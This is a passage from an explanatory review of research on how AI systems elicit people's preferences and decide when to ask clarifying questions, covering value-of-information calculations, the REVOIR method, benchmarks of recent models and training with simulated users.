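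4. It tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it.

Flattening the prior matters because careless demonstrations can mislead the robot. If the cup happened to pass close to the bystander several times, the robot may have inferred that the person demonstrating wanted this. Without flattening, it would waste its first questions correcting the mistake.

The instruction in the last step also changes what an answer means. Merker and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, but multiply each feature's contribution by the attention it receives:

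P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d = sum of (attention × weight × difference in the feature)

Suppose distance from the laptop has a weight of 2 and distance from the bystander a weight of 1. Movement A passes one unit further from the bystander than B does, but one unit closer to the laptop. A person who considers both features has d = 1 − 2 = −1 and picks A 27% of the time. A person who considers only the bystander has d = 1 and picks A 73% of the time. The robot will therefore misread the answer if it wrongly assumes that the person followed the instruction.

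In simulations of two tasks, the new prior improved the robot's performance over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, in a task where the teacher had neglected two features. The prior alone produced these gains, without instructions about where to look.

Merker and colleagues then tested both parts with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. The new prior and the instructions each improved what the robot learned by about the same amount, and they worked best together. The instructions also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reduced workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. But people didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't significantly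 prefer having instructions.

An earlier group had corrected the robot by moving its arm. They reported much more physical effort than the people who chose between movements (31.7 compared with 3.8), but their overall workload was not significantly different.

The user study tested only part of the method. A simulated teacher gave the demonstrations, and the researchers told the system which feature that teacher had neglected. They also told participants what to want, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop. The results show that people can answer focused questions about a goal they have been given, which is easier than working out their own preferences.

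### Correcting the system's inferences

A system can also state what it has inferred and let the person correct it. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. A language model first wrote reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth or humour. The system inferred each person's preferences using only these dimensions.

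Each person made 20 choices. One group saw no inferences. After each choice, the other groups saw three inferences, such as a liking for emotionally deep films. Some people could keep or remove each inference, while others could change it on a five-level scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

The system averaged this feedback for each dimension and used the result as a prior. Suppose it infers four times that the manager likes short replies, each time with a strength of 0.8. She keeps the inference three times and removes it once. The removal counts as 0, so the average is (3 × 0.8 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.6. The system then looks for weights that explain her choices while keeping the weight for short replies close to 0.6.

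The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how accurately the system predicted choices it had not learned from. The first row compares the ten named dimensions with ten random ones, and the other rows show what the feedback added.

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Use named dimensions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Let people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Let people change inferences on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

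All the gains were statistically significant, but the small loss was not. Feedback helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. But the largest gains came from restricting the system to sensible dimensions, which required nothing from the person.

People preferred summaries of their tastes that used their feedback, even for films, where keeping or removing inferences hadn't improved the predictions. The summaries used different settings from the accuracy analysis, so the comparison isn't exact, but people approving of a summary isn't enough to show that it is accurate.

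People often accept a false account of their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain why. Four times per person, Wu secretly swapped the answers, so that the one they had rejected was presented as their choice when they were asked to explain it. They failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. One person chose an answer about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil, then, after the swap, praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate" claim that the morning star is the brightest object after the moon and sun.

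Nine people who had not objected to any swaps at the time described them in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people noticed more than they reported. The page also showed only one answer, so people couldn't compare it with the other. They had little reason to care about either answer. Wu notes that in earlier research, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the subject was their own moral views. The manager would probably object if the software misstated a rule she felt strongly about. But if she leaves an inference unchanged, the software should treat that as weaker evidence than something she says unprompted. It could also ask her to choose between the inference and its opposite, so that she can't agree without reading them.

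### Refining a vague description

People often describe what they want with words such as "original" or "warm", which have many possible meanings. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriFy, a system that turns such descriptions into programs that score texts. A language model writes ten ways to measure the quality described, and the system scores their variety from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, it asks for clarification before writing any programs. Between 30 and 65, it proposes programs and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it proposes programs and invites the user to raise something new.

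A study compared AttriFy with an ordinary chatbot that proposed programs at every step. Thirty-two people spent 15 minutes with each, describing what mattered to them in student essays. They rated both highly for helping them express what they meant, with no significant difference. For a similar task, 12 would choose AttriFy, 16 the chatbot, and four had no preference.

Clarification made descriptions vaguer almost as often as it made them more precise. Across 184 pairs of successive answers on the same topic, the vagueness score rose in 85, fell in 89 and stayed the same in ten. One participant first named strong reasoning, then added empirical evidence, credible sources and the integration of findings, and the score rose from 39 to 62. The rise isn't necessarily a failure, because the participant had said more about what they wanted, but each addition raised new questions about how to measure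 it. The original description may have seemed precise only because the system hadn't accounted for those questions.

Some people found it helpful to break a feeling into parts. One participant said that "voice" finally made sense when the ordinary chatbot divided it into things like sensory details and vulnerability. But the same participant complained that AttriFy kept returning to facts and structure, "which isn't how I know a piece is honest". The system could instead show two essays and ask which is more honest. The participant could answer that question, though the system would then have to infer what makes an essay honest.

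Approval was again a poor guide to accuracy. People accepted about 90% of the proposed programs with either system. When Holter and colleagues ran the programs on 200 essays, 38% of the programs gave more than half the essays a score of zero. Most relied on fixed lists of words. People may have approved a program because its description sounded relevant, without checking how it scored actual essays.

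### When the question shapes the answer

All these methods assume that the person already has a preference that a question can uncover. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of evidence for constructed preferences. People may choose A over B but rate B higher when they score the two separately. They respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which mean the same thing, and the order of the options can change their choice. If the manager chooses a short reply over an apologetic one but scores the apologetic one higher, neither answer is clearly her real preference.

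Small changes in wording can matter too. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose. They taught participants the rules of a driving game that gives points for coins and for reaching a destination, then asked them to compare short routes. People can judge a route by the points it earns or by how good the driver's decisions were. A route that collects coins while heading away from the destination may do well on points but badly on decisions.

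Participants' choices moved significantly towards the intended standard when the researchers displayed the relevant numbers for each route or trained people to calculate them. Rewording the question had a smaller effect. With nine people in each group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards the points standard, compared with "Which path do you prefer?". Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to promote one standard significantly moved people towards a different one, so a designer can't assume a new wording will have the intended effect.

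Naming a feature may also make it seem more important than it is. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, instructions to focus on a single neglected feature helped at first, but performance then declined. The answers didn't include how to balance that feature against the others, so its weight kept growing. The squares of the weights could not add up to more than 1, so if the weight on the bystander reached 0.8, the weight on the laptop could be at most 0.6. One person in the user study wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. The manager could have the same difficulty if the software marks apologies as uncertain, and she may start to demand them in replies where she wouldn't otherwise have missed them.

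Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. They found that answers closer to the learner's assumptions usually helped it learn what people wanted. Their reply is convincing for the driving game, where they had told people how many points each event was worth. But nobody has given the manager point values, so a question that changes her answers may also change what she thinks she wants.

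Li and colleagues looked for such a change by comparing how often people said yes to each test item after answering GPT-4's questions and after writing a description. They found no overall shift. This is some evidence against large effects, but the groups were small, and changes in opposite directions would cancel out. Writing a description also makes people think about their preferences, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have said without any prompting.

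A preference can also be worth following even if a question helped create it. Suppose a made-up case reminds the manager of bereaved customers, and she decides they need longer replies. The question changed her view by raising a relevant consideration, and she would probably be glad it did. That is different from agreeing with a leading question such as "You'd want an apology here, wouldn't you?" If she has a reason for her new view, she is more likely to keep it when the software rephrases the question.

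### Checking the answers

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a genuine preference should stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent questions, fit the person's related attitudes and predict what they actually do. The software could check the manager's answers in several ways:

- **Repeat a question later.** A different answer may mean that she has no settled view.
- **Reverse the wording.** "Does a good reply have to apologise?" and "Can a reply be good without an apology?" should get opposite answers. If she says yes to both, she may be agreeing with whatever the software suggests.
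- **Swap the order of two options.** If she always picks the one on the left, her choices say little about the replies.
- **Offer "no preference" as an answer.** Ghafouri and colleagues report that adding "I don't know" to surveys changes the results dramatically.
- **Compare her answers with her behaviour.** If she says that every reply needs an apology but regularly sends replies without one, the software has probably misunderstood her rule.

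Such checks can change the conclusions developers draw from preference data. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistencies lean in a particular direction, so collecting more ratings would not average them out. But they don't recommend discarding every inconsistent answer, because someone torn between two good reasons still reveals what those reasons are.

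To test whether naming a feature inflates its weight, the software can first show pairs of replies without saying how they differ. Suppose the manager prefers the apologetic reply in 88% of otherwise identical pairs, which corresponds to a weight of 2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If the figure rises to 98% after the software mentions apologies, the weight has doubled to 4. She may have realised that apologies matter more than she thought, or she may just be noticing them more. The software can wait a few days and show her similar pairs without mentioning apologies. If the figure falls back to 88%, the lower weight better predicts how she will judge replies without a reminder about apologies.

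## When to ask and when to act

Every question takes some of the manager's time, so the software has to judge whether her answer would improve its next reply enough to be worth asking for. The value of information is the average improvement in the outcome that an answer brings, before subtracting the cost of asking. Researchers usually trace the idea to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). In words, the calculation is:

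value of an answer = average, over the possible answers, of the best expected result after hearing it − best expected result without it

### What an answer is worth

Suppose again that the six lists are equally likely, and score a good reply as 1 and a bad one as 0. If the software can write a short, plain, apologetic reply, that reply satisfies all six lists and is certain to score 1. There are still 2.58 bits of uncertainty about her rule, but asking a question has no value because no answer could raise the score.

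Now suppose the company's lawyers require any apology to explain in full what went wrong, so a reply can't be both short and apologetic. A short, plain reply with no apology satisfies two of the six lists, and so does a long, plain reply with an apology. No reply can satisfy the other two, which require both brevity and an apology. The software therefore succeeds one time in three with either reply.

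Consider two questions it could ask first:

- **Does a good reply have to use plain words?** Three lists remain after either answer. In each group of three, one list accepts the short reply, one accepts the long apology, and one accepts neither. The chance of success is still 1/3, so the answer is worth nothing.
- **Is a short, plain reply with no apology good?** She says yes one time in three, and the software sends that reply, which is certain to succeed. She says no two times in three, which leaves four lists, two of which accept the long apology. The chance of success is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the answer is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

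The second question is worth asking if the burden of asking it is less than a third of the value of a good reply. The table lists three other questions.

| What the software learns | Expected information | Chance of a good reply | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she requires plain words | 1 bit | 1/3 | 0 |
| Whether a short, ornate reply with no apology is good | 0.65 bits | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Whether a short, plain reply with no apology is good | 0.92 bits | 2/3 | 1/3 |
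| Which of the short reply and the long apology is good, or neither | 1.58 bits | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Her whole list | 2.58 bits | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The question about plain words gives more information than two of the others, but it has no value here because the software can use plain words whatever she answers. An answer has value only if it could change what the software does, so her whole list is worth no more than her verdict on a single reply.

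*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves that, leaving aside the burden of asking, an answer never lowers the expected result, because the software can still do anything it could have done without the answer. The proof assumes that the software has the right probabilities for each answer and that asking leaves the same actions available. The second assumption fails if the customer gives up while the software waits for the manager.

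The paper also shows that the value of an answer equals its expected information gain if the software's only job is to state how probable each rule is and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Choosing questions by information gain therefore makes sense when the goal is to know the rule, but it can waste questions when the goal is to send a good reply.

### Facts that change the plan

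The same distinction matters when the missing information is a fact rather than a preference. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a person called the operator knows things that the records leave out. They measure how much each hidden fact matters in three steps:

1. They set up the planning problem twice, with the fact and without it.
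2. They give any plan a loss in each version. The loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1, and a plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1.
3. They look for the plan whose larger loss is as small as possible. That loss is the fact's regret.

If one plan is best in both versions, the regret is zero and there is no reason to ask. The regret calculation, like Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case method, requires no probabilities.

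A fact can lower the best possible outcome without being worth asking about. In one task, a sweet factory chooses a blend of ingredients. Today's price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret from not knowing it is zero. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret from not knowing it is 0.093.

A fact's value also depends on what other information the planner has. In a task about door-to-door rides, one vehicle has to be back by 10:00, although the records list 11:40. Not knowing this leads to a regret of 0.353 if the planner has only the records, but only 0.007 if it has all the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret rises from zero to 0.141 once the planner has the other facts. Software that values questions one at a time could easily skip the question about the ride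 limit, because the answer has no value until the other facts are known.

### Policies for asking and acting

Always asking is reasonable when mistakes have serious consequences and decisions are rare. It would be sensible everywhere if questions were no burden, since an answer can't lower the expected result. But people get tired of questions, and they may start to approve whatever the software suggests.

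Many systems ask only when their uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *CLAIM* relies partly on such a threshold to label its training data. It collects answers to a request from several language models and marks the request as needing clarification if the entropy of those answers is at least 0.45. A reasoning model also judges whether the request is complete, and another model decides when the two tests disagree. The paper includes the second test because models sometimes give many different answers to a request that reasonable assumptions would settle, and sometimes agree even though essential information is missing.

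Measuring disagreement between answers is better than measuring uncertainty about rules. If every model wrote the manager a short, plain, apologetic reply, their answers would agree and the system would not ask her a question. But a threshold still does not account for what is at stake. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) also criticise this weakness and propose weighing the expected benefit of each question against the effort it demands of the user.

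When an answer would settle the matter completely, the comparison is simple:

ask if (chance that the best guess is wrong) × (loss if it is wrong) > cost of asking

Suppose the software has a 10% chance of being wrong and asking a question counts as a loss of 1. If a mistake is a loss of 5, the expected loss from acting is 0.5 and the software should act, but if a mistake is a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10 and it should ask. The uncertainty is 0.47 bits in both cases, so no single threshold on uncertainty gives the right decision in both. Software should therefore ask more questions before irreversible actions, even if it is usually right.

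The formula also shows why it can be worthwhile to ask about judgements that the software will reuse. Suppose a careful conversation about apologies takes the manager effort equal to the value of two good replies, and raises each reply's chance of success by a third. The conversation is worthwhile if it applies to seven replies, but not if it applies to only one. This assumes she would otherwise let the same mistake happen seven times. If she would object to the first bad reply, the conversation saves much less.

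Objections like hers also let the software act first and accept correction. Suppose the manager reads each draft before it goes out. The software can write the short, plain reply straight away. If she rejects it, the software has the same information it would have gained by asking about that reply, and it writes the long apology instead. The final chance of success is 2/3 either way. Asking first always requires her to answer a question, while drafting first leads to a rejection two times in three. Drafting is therefore better as long as a rejection is less than one and a half times as much trouble for her as a question. If the reply goes directly to the customer, a bad one can do far more harm than that, and the software should ask first.

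The software can also look for an action that every plausible reading permits. The short, plain, apologetic reply was one until the lawyers intervened. An answer to a factual question can often cover several readings. In tests for *Rational Clarification*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" by listing actors from several versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the star of the 1947 film. With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini's direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. But the scoring didn't penalise length, and someone who wanted one name might have preferred a question. Covering several readings also wouldn't work when they call for contradictory replies, because the company can't send a customer both.

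Timing affects each of these policies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking mid-task as a value-of-information problem that weighs the benefit of an answer against interruption and delay. It argues that the value of asking should depend on when the agent asks. If the agent asks early, the question may concern a choice that never arises, but if it waits, it may already have built half its work on the wrong assumption.

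### How REVOIR decides

*Rational Clarification* turns these calculations into a working method called REVOIR, which a language model carries out in ordinary language. For an ambiguous factual question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes five things the user might mean and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts an answer and scores how well that answer would serve each meaning. The weighted average, minus any cost, is the value of answering now.
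3. It writes five clarifying questions. For each question, it imagines how a user with each meaning would reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that answer.
4. It averages these scores for each question and subtracts the costs of reading the question and writing a reply. The highest result is the value of asking.
5. If the user will be able to correct a bad answer, the model imagines those corrections too and adds their expected benefit to the value of answering now.
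6. It asks the best question if asking is worth more than answering. After the user replies, it starts again.

The user sets the penalties as word budgets. A message within its budget has a penalty of 0. Above the budget, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the budget.

The researchers also tested REVOIR on household planning, where an assistant had to prepare breakfasts for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. In this test, the assistant asked all its questions before it started cooking. The table shows the percentage of preferences the assistant satisfied. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model. "Familiar people" are those whose preferences the fine-tuned method had seen in training. When REVOIR had examples, they were the full preference profiles of those same people.

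| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Planner told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

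With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, while the fine-tuned policy satisfied 43% to 44% and asked nearly five times as many questions. The 56% for new people is the fairer figure, because the examples already included the right profile for familiar people. Without examples, REVOIR roughly matched the policy of always asking, with about a tenth of the questions. Its lead over always asking therefore came from the examples of other people's preferences, but the method itself reduced the number of questions.

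REVOIR may have stopped asking too soon. It stopped after about two questions, although the researchers set the penalty for each question at only 0.05 of a percentage point of satisfaction, and a planner that knew every preference did almost ten points better for new people. One possible reason is that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that become useful in combination, like the one about the ride limit. But more questions wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the policy that asked 22 did worse than REVOIR.

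### When correction makes asking pointless

The researchers tested the effect of corrections on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions. In one version, the conversation ended after the assistant's first answer, while in the other, a simulated user could reject an answer and explain what they had meant. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with budgets of 300 words for the assistant's messages and 150 for the user's. Correctness is scored from 0 to 1.

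| Method | Questions, no correction | Correctness | Questions, with correction | Corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Highest information gain | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

When users could correct it, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.18 to 3.63. That total rose for every other method in the table, and it rose slightly for REVOIR too under the tightest word budget, from 1.94 to 2.24. Correctness scores fall in a narrow range, between 0.495 for answering immediately and 0.619 for a model that saw the right answer and reworded it, so REVOIR's main advantage here is that it saves the user time.

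These results depend on users who notice mistakes and explain them. The simulated user always wrote a sentence pointing towards the intended meaning, but real people are often less helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people act as operators in 79 planning sessions and answer an AI agent in their own words. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. When an ordinary language model played the operator, only 7% of its replies to wrong plans left out that fact.

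A bare "no" is enough when the software has only two sensible options, such as the manager's short reply and long apology. It is much less useful to an agent that has to guess which of five facts it missed. Even so, correction worked fairly well in these sessions. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 32.9% of them, and its final plan in 7.6%.

People may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. To check the simulated user in the CondAmbigQA tests, nine people read conversations, took the role of the person asking and said whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those ten conflicted with what the person in the scenario had meant. An assistant that relies on users to correct it would have learned nothing from these six mistakes.

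### How often recent models ask

A language model can decide whether to ask without any explicit calculation, but in the CondAmbigQA tests, reasoning models did this worse when they reasoned more. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, and above the "low" setting it asked for very few clarifications, while its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra effort to improve their answers to the question as they understood it, and did little to check that understanding.

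Some of this restraint may be reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions when it expected users to correct its answers, which would often be the right choice based on the value of information. But GPT-5.4-mini asked few questions even when it had only one chance to answer, and its answers were less correct than REVOIR's.

Newer models still ask about the wrong things. Tang and colleagues tested four models from 2026 on their planning tasks, using a simulated operator modelled on real people's replies. They told the models that the first plan would count, which gave the models a reason to ask before planning.

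| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

All four models planned far better when they had every fact at the start, so most of their losses came from facts they failed to find out. The researchers had paired many of the important facts with a similar one that didn't affect the best plan, such as a return time for the other vehicle. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the similar but irrelevant ones. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned only 37% of the important facts.

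The rules of the test made asking harder than it usually is. The operator answered only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. A real dispatcher would probably have mentioned that a driver had to be back by ten. The models may also ask more or less often in everyday use than in this benchmark. The counts do show that the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of whether it identifies the information it needs.

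### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish guidance on when their models should ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) told the model to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, a comparison close to the value of information. It also told the model to look for the missing information in files or on the web before asking the user. Unless a mistake would be too harmful or the request was too vague, the model should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help.

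In OpenAI's examples, a model asked for popular colleges in Rochester should assume Rochester, New York, and invite a correction, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds of the user's time. If someone wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should first ask about tone and memories, because a generic card would hardly help. The model should not ask questions when a program will read the output and the developer has asked for only code.

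The guidance was more cautious about actions that are hard to undo. If a user asks the model to clean up their email, it should offer to archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving suits both a user who never wants to see the promotions again and one who later needs a receipt. For longer tasks, the document recommended agreeing in advance on what the model may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop to ask. It also warned that frequent requests to approve trivial steps could teach people to approve everything.

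In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a new example in which the model compares job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should now cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. The new version also gives the guidance on controlling side effects a lower level of authority, so users can explicitly override it. The same post contrasts OpenAI's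 rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue.

These documents describe what a developer intends, and models don't always follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. A model instructed to weigh downsides also still has to do the hard part, which is estimating how likely it is to be wrong.

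### When the estimate misreads the person

Software that misunderstands the manager will also misjudge how much it needs to ask her, which is a serious objection to all these methods. Suppose a reply can't be both short and apologetic, and the software gives a 95% probability to "short" and 5% to "apologises". It estimates that asking would raise its chance of success from 95% to 100%, so the answer seems to be worth 0.05. If asking counts as a loss of 0.1, it sends the short reply. But if her marks support both rules equally, the answer is worth 0.5, ten times what the overconfident software estimated, and it should have asked.

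In the household tests, REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its beliefs about the person's preferences. In the results above, it kept a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the person avoids dairy. The researchers also tried a version that kept a handful of complete preference profiles and compared those. Without examples, this version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ReAct. It used the same rule for deciding when to ask and asked about as many questions, but it started from less accurate beliefs about the person.

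In another test, simulated users in the CondAmbigQA conversations sometimes gave dismissive replies, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's internal model of the user didn't allow for this, but when one question in five got such a reply, it still gave more correct answers than the other methods if its first answer was final. This is reassuring about inattentive users, but it doesn't answer the objection. A dismissive reply changes the software's beliefs little, whereas a misreading makes them wrong from the start and makes the software less likely to ask the question that would reveal the error.

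Abandoning the calculation wouldn't solve this problem, because software that decides by implicit judgment or by a threshold relies on the same beliefs. A developer can at least check an explicit estimate. If the software predicted that 95% of its replies would be good and the manager accepts only 60%, it has undervalued questions, and the developer can correct this.

The software can also reserve some probability for a rule that isn't on its list. Suppose it reserves 5%, all the readings on the list favour the same action, and asking a question carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for a mistake is 2, the expected penalty for acting is 0.1, so the software should act. If the penalty for a mistake is 100, the expected penalty for acting is 5, so it should ask first. The reserved probability is a guess, but it makes the software ask mainly when a mistake would be serious.

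For such a check, the software can show the manager the exact reply it is about to send and ask whether to go ahead. A question about apologies helps only if the misunderstanding is about apologies, but reading the reply lets her catch a problem that is on none of the software's lists, as long as the software doesn't ask so often that she stops reading.

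## Training models to ask better questions

Methods such as REVOIR add a calculation to an existing language model. Developers can also train the model itself to ask better questions, but the usual way of training chatbots does little to reward asking questions at all.

### Why a guess beats a question

In RLHF, raters usually compare single replies to the same message. Suppose again that a reply to a customer can't be both short and apologetic. A short reply is good one time in three, and asking the right question first raises the chance of a good reply to two in three. If many raters, whose own rules vary in the same way, compare the short reply with the question, a third of them see the reply they wanted and don't need the question. The others see a flawed reply beside a question, and to prefer the question they have to imagine the better reply that would follow their answer.

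In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chatbots tend to assume one meaning of an ambiguous request, but they don't test that explanation directly. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research consistent with it, which found that models asked fewer follow-up questions after RLHF.

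Zhang and colleagues' solution is to judge a question by how the conversation turns out. They used real Google searches for which several people had supplied answers, and trained models in four steps:

1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions.
2. For each accepted answer to the search, a simulated user who wants that answer responds to each question. If a search mentions "football", one user may mean soccer and another the American game.
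3. A second model answers each user.
4. The score of a question is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. Training makes high-scoring questions more likely than low-scoring ones.

In one version, the model can also answer directly, and the direct answer is compared with the questions using the same score. If six in ten users mean soccer, an answer about soccer scores at most 0.6, while a question that leads to the right answer for nine in ten users scores 0.9. Ties go to the direct answer, so the model isn't rewarded for needless questions.

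The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and fall when a system gives wrong answers or misses right ones. "Ratings of single replies" means that an existing reward model trained on such ratings scored the questions.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 21.4 | 24.8 | 21.4 |
| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated future turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
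| Asks or answers, trained on simulated future turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Models trained with simulated next turns scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than models trained on single-reply ratings. Some of this gain may come from hints, because the simulated users knew the answer they wanted. The researchers discarded any response that contained the answer, but F1 also rose on searches with only one accepted answer, where there was no ambiguity to resolve.

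The models learned what to ask better than when to ask. The version that could either ask a question or answer directly asked one for 56% to 61% of the searches. With Llama 2, its decisions matched people's judgements of which searches were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions. It did somewhat better at answering directly when its answer would have been right.

### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

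In most work in this area, researchers start with a complete account of what someone wants and hide part of it from the model. A simulated user with access to the full account answers the model's questions, and the model's reward depends on how much of the hidden part it recovers. In the manager's case, the full account might be "short, plain and apologetic" and the visible request "write a short reply". This way, the researchers know exactly what is missing and don't need recordings of real conversations.

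Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) applied this method to image generation in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started with detailed photograph descriptions written by people and kept 479 of them.

1. A language model splits each description into 20 to 45 details. It gives each detail a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the image would change without it, and writes a yes-or-no check for it.
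2. A program hides between one and 15 details, picking important ones more often.
3. Another model turns the remaining details into a natural request.
4. The assistant asks one question at a time. The simulated user has instructions to answer only what the assistant asked, with one detail at most.
5. The assistant writes a full description for the image generator, and a judge model checks which hidden details it contains.

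The score is:

recovery = weight of the hidden details recovered ÷ weight of all hidden details

One request described a yellow caution sign on a pole. The request had eight hidden details, with weights totaling 5.4. Three of them were the horse and buggy on the sign (0.9), the blue sky (0.7) and a tree (0.5). An assistant that recovered only these three would score 2.1/5.4, or 39%. If every detail counted equally, it would score 3/8, or 38%.

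The two versions of the score were nearly always this close, and they ranked the assistants in the same order. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore used equal weights for the training reward and the main results. The program still used importance to choose which details to hide, so it was nearly twice as likely to hide the horse and buggy first as the tree. But a person who wanted this picture would probably mention the horse and buggy and leave out the tree.

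The assistant was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, it held 32 conversations about each request and could ask one question per hidden detail. Training then made the choices from a conversation more likely if it recovered more of these details than the average for that request, and less likely otherwise.

One copy trained with patient users, who answered every question. Another trained with users who could stop early:

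P(user answers at most b questions) = (b/B)^1.5

B is the number of questions allowed. If B is 10, there is a 35% chance that the user answers five or fewer, and the user answers 6.5 on average.

On 78 new photographs, with patient users, the model recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When the assistants couldn't ask questions, the original model recovered 15% and the copy trained with patient users 14%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses. Training with impatient users had no clear benefit, even when the test users were also impatient. With those test users, the copy trained with impatient users recovered 66% of the details, compared with 69% for the copy trained with patient users.

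When the trained models could choose when to stop asking questions, they asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 points less. This isn't surprising, because they never made that choice during training.

The trained assistant also learned to ask broader questions. The simulated user revealed two or more hidden details in 31% of its answers, though it was told to reveal only one. Nearly all of these details were on the topic the assistant had asked about, so the assistant was not simply exploiting a talkative user. But the gain came partly from getting more details per answer, not only from choosing better topics.

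### The test with 76 people

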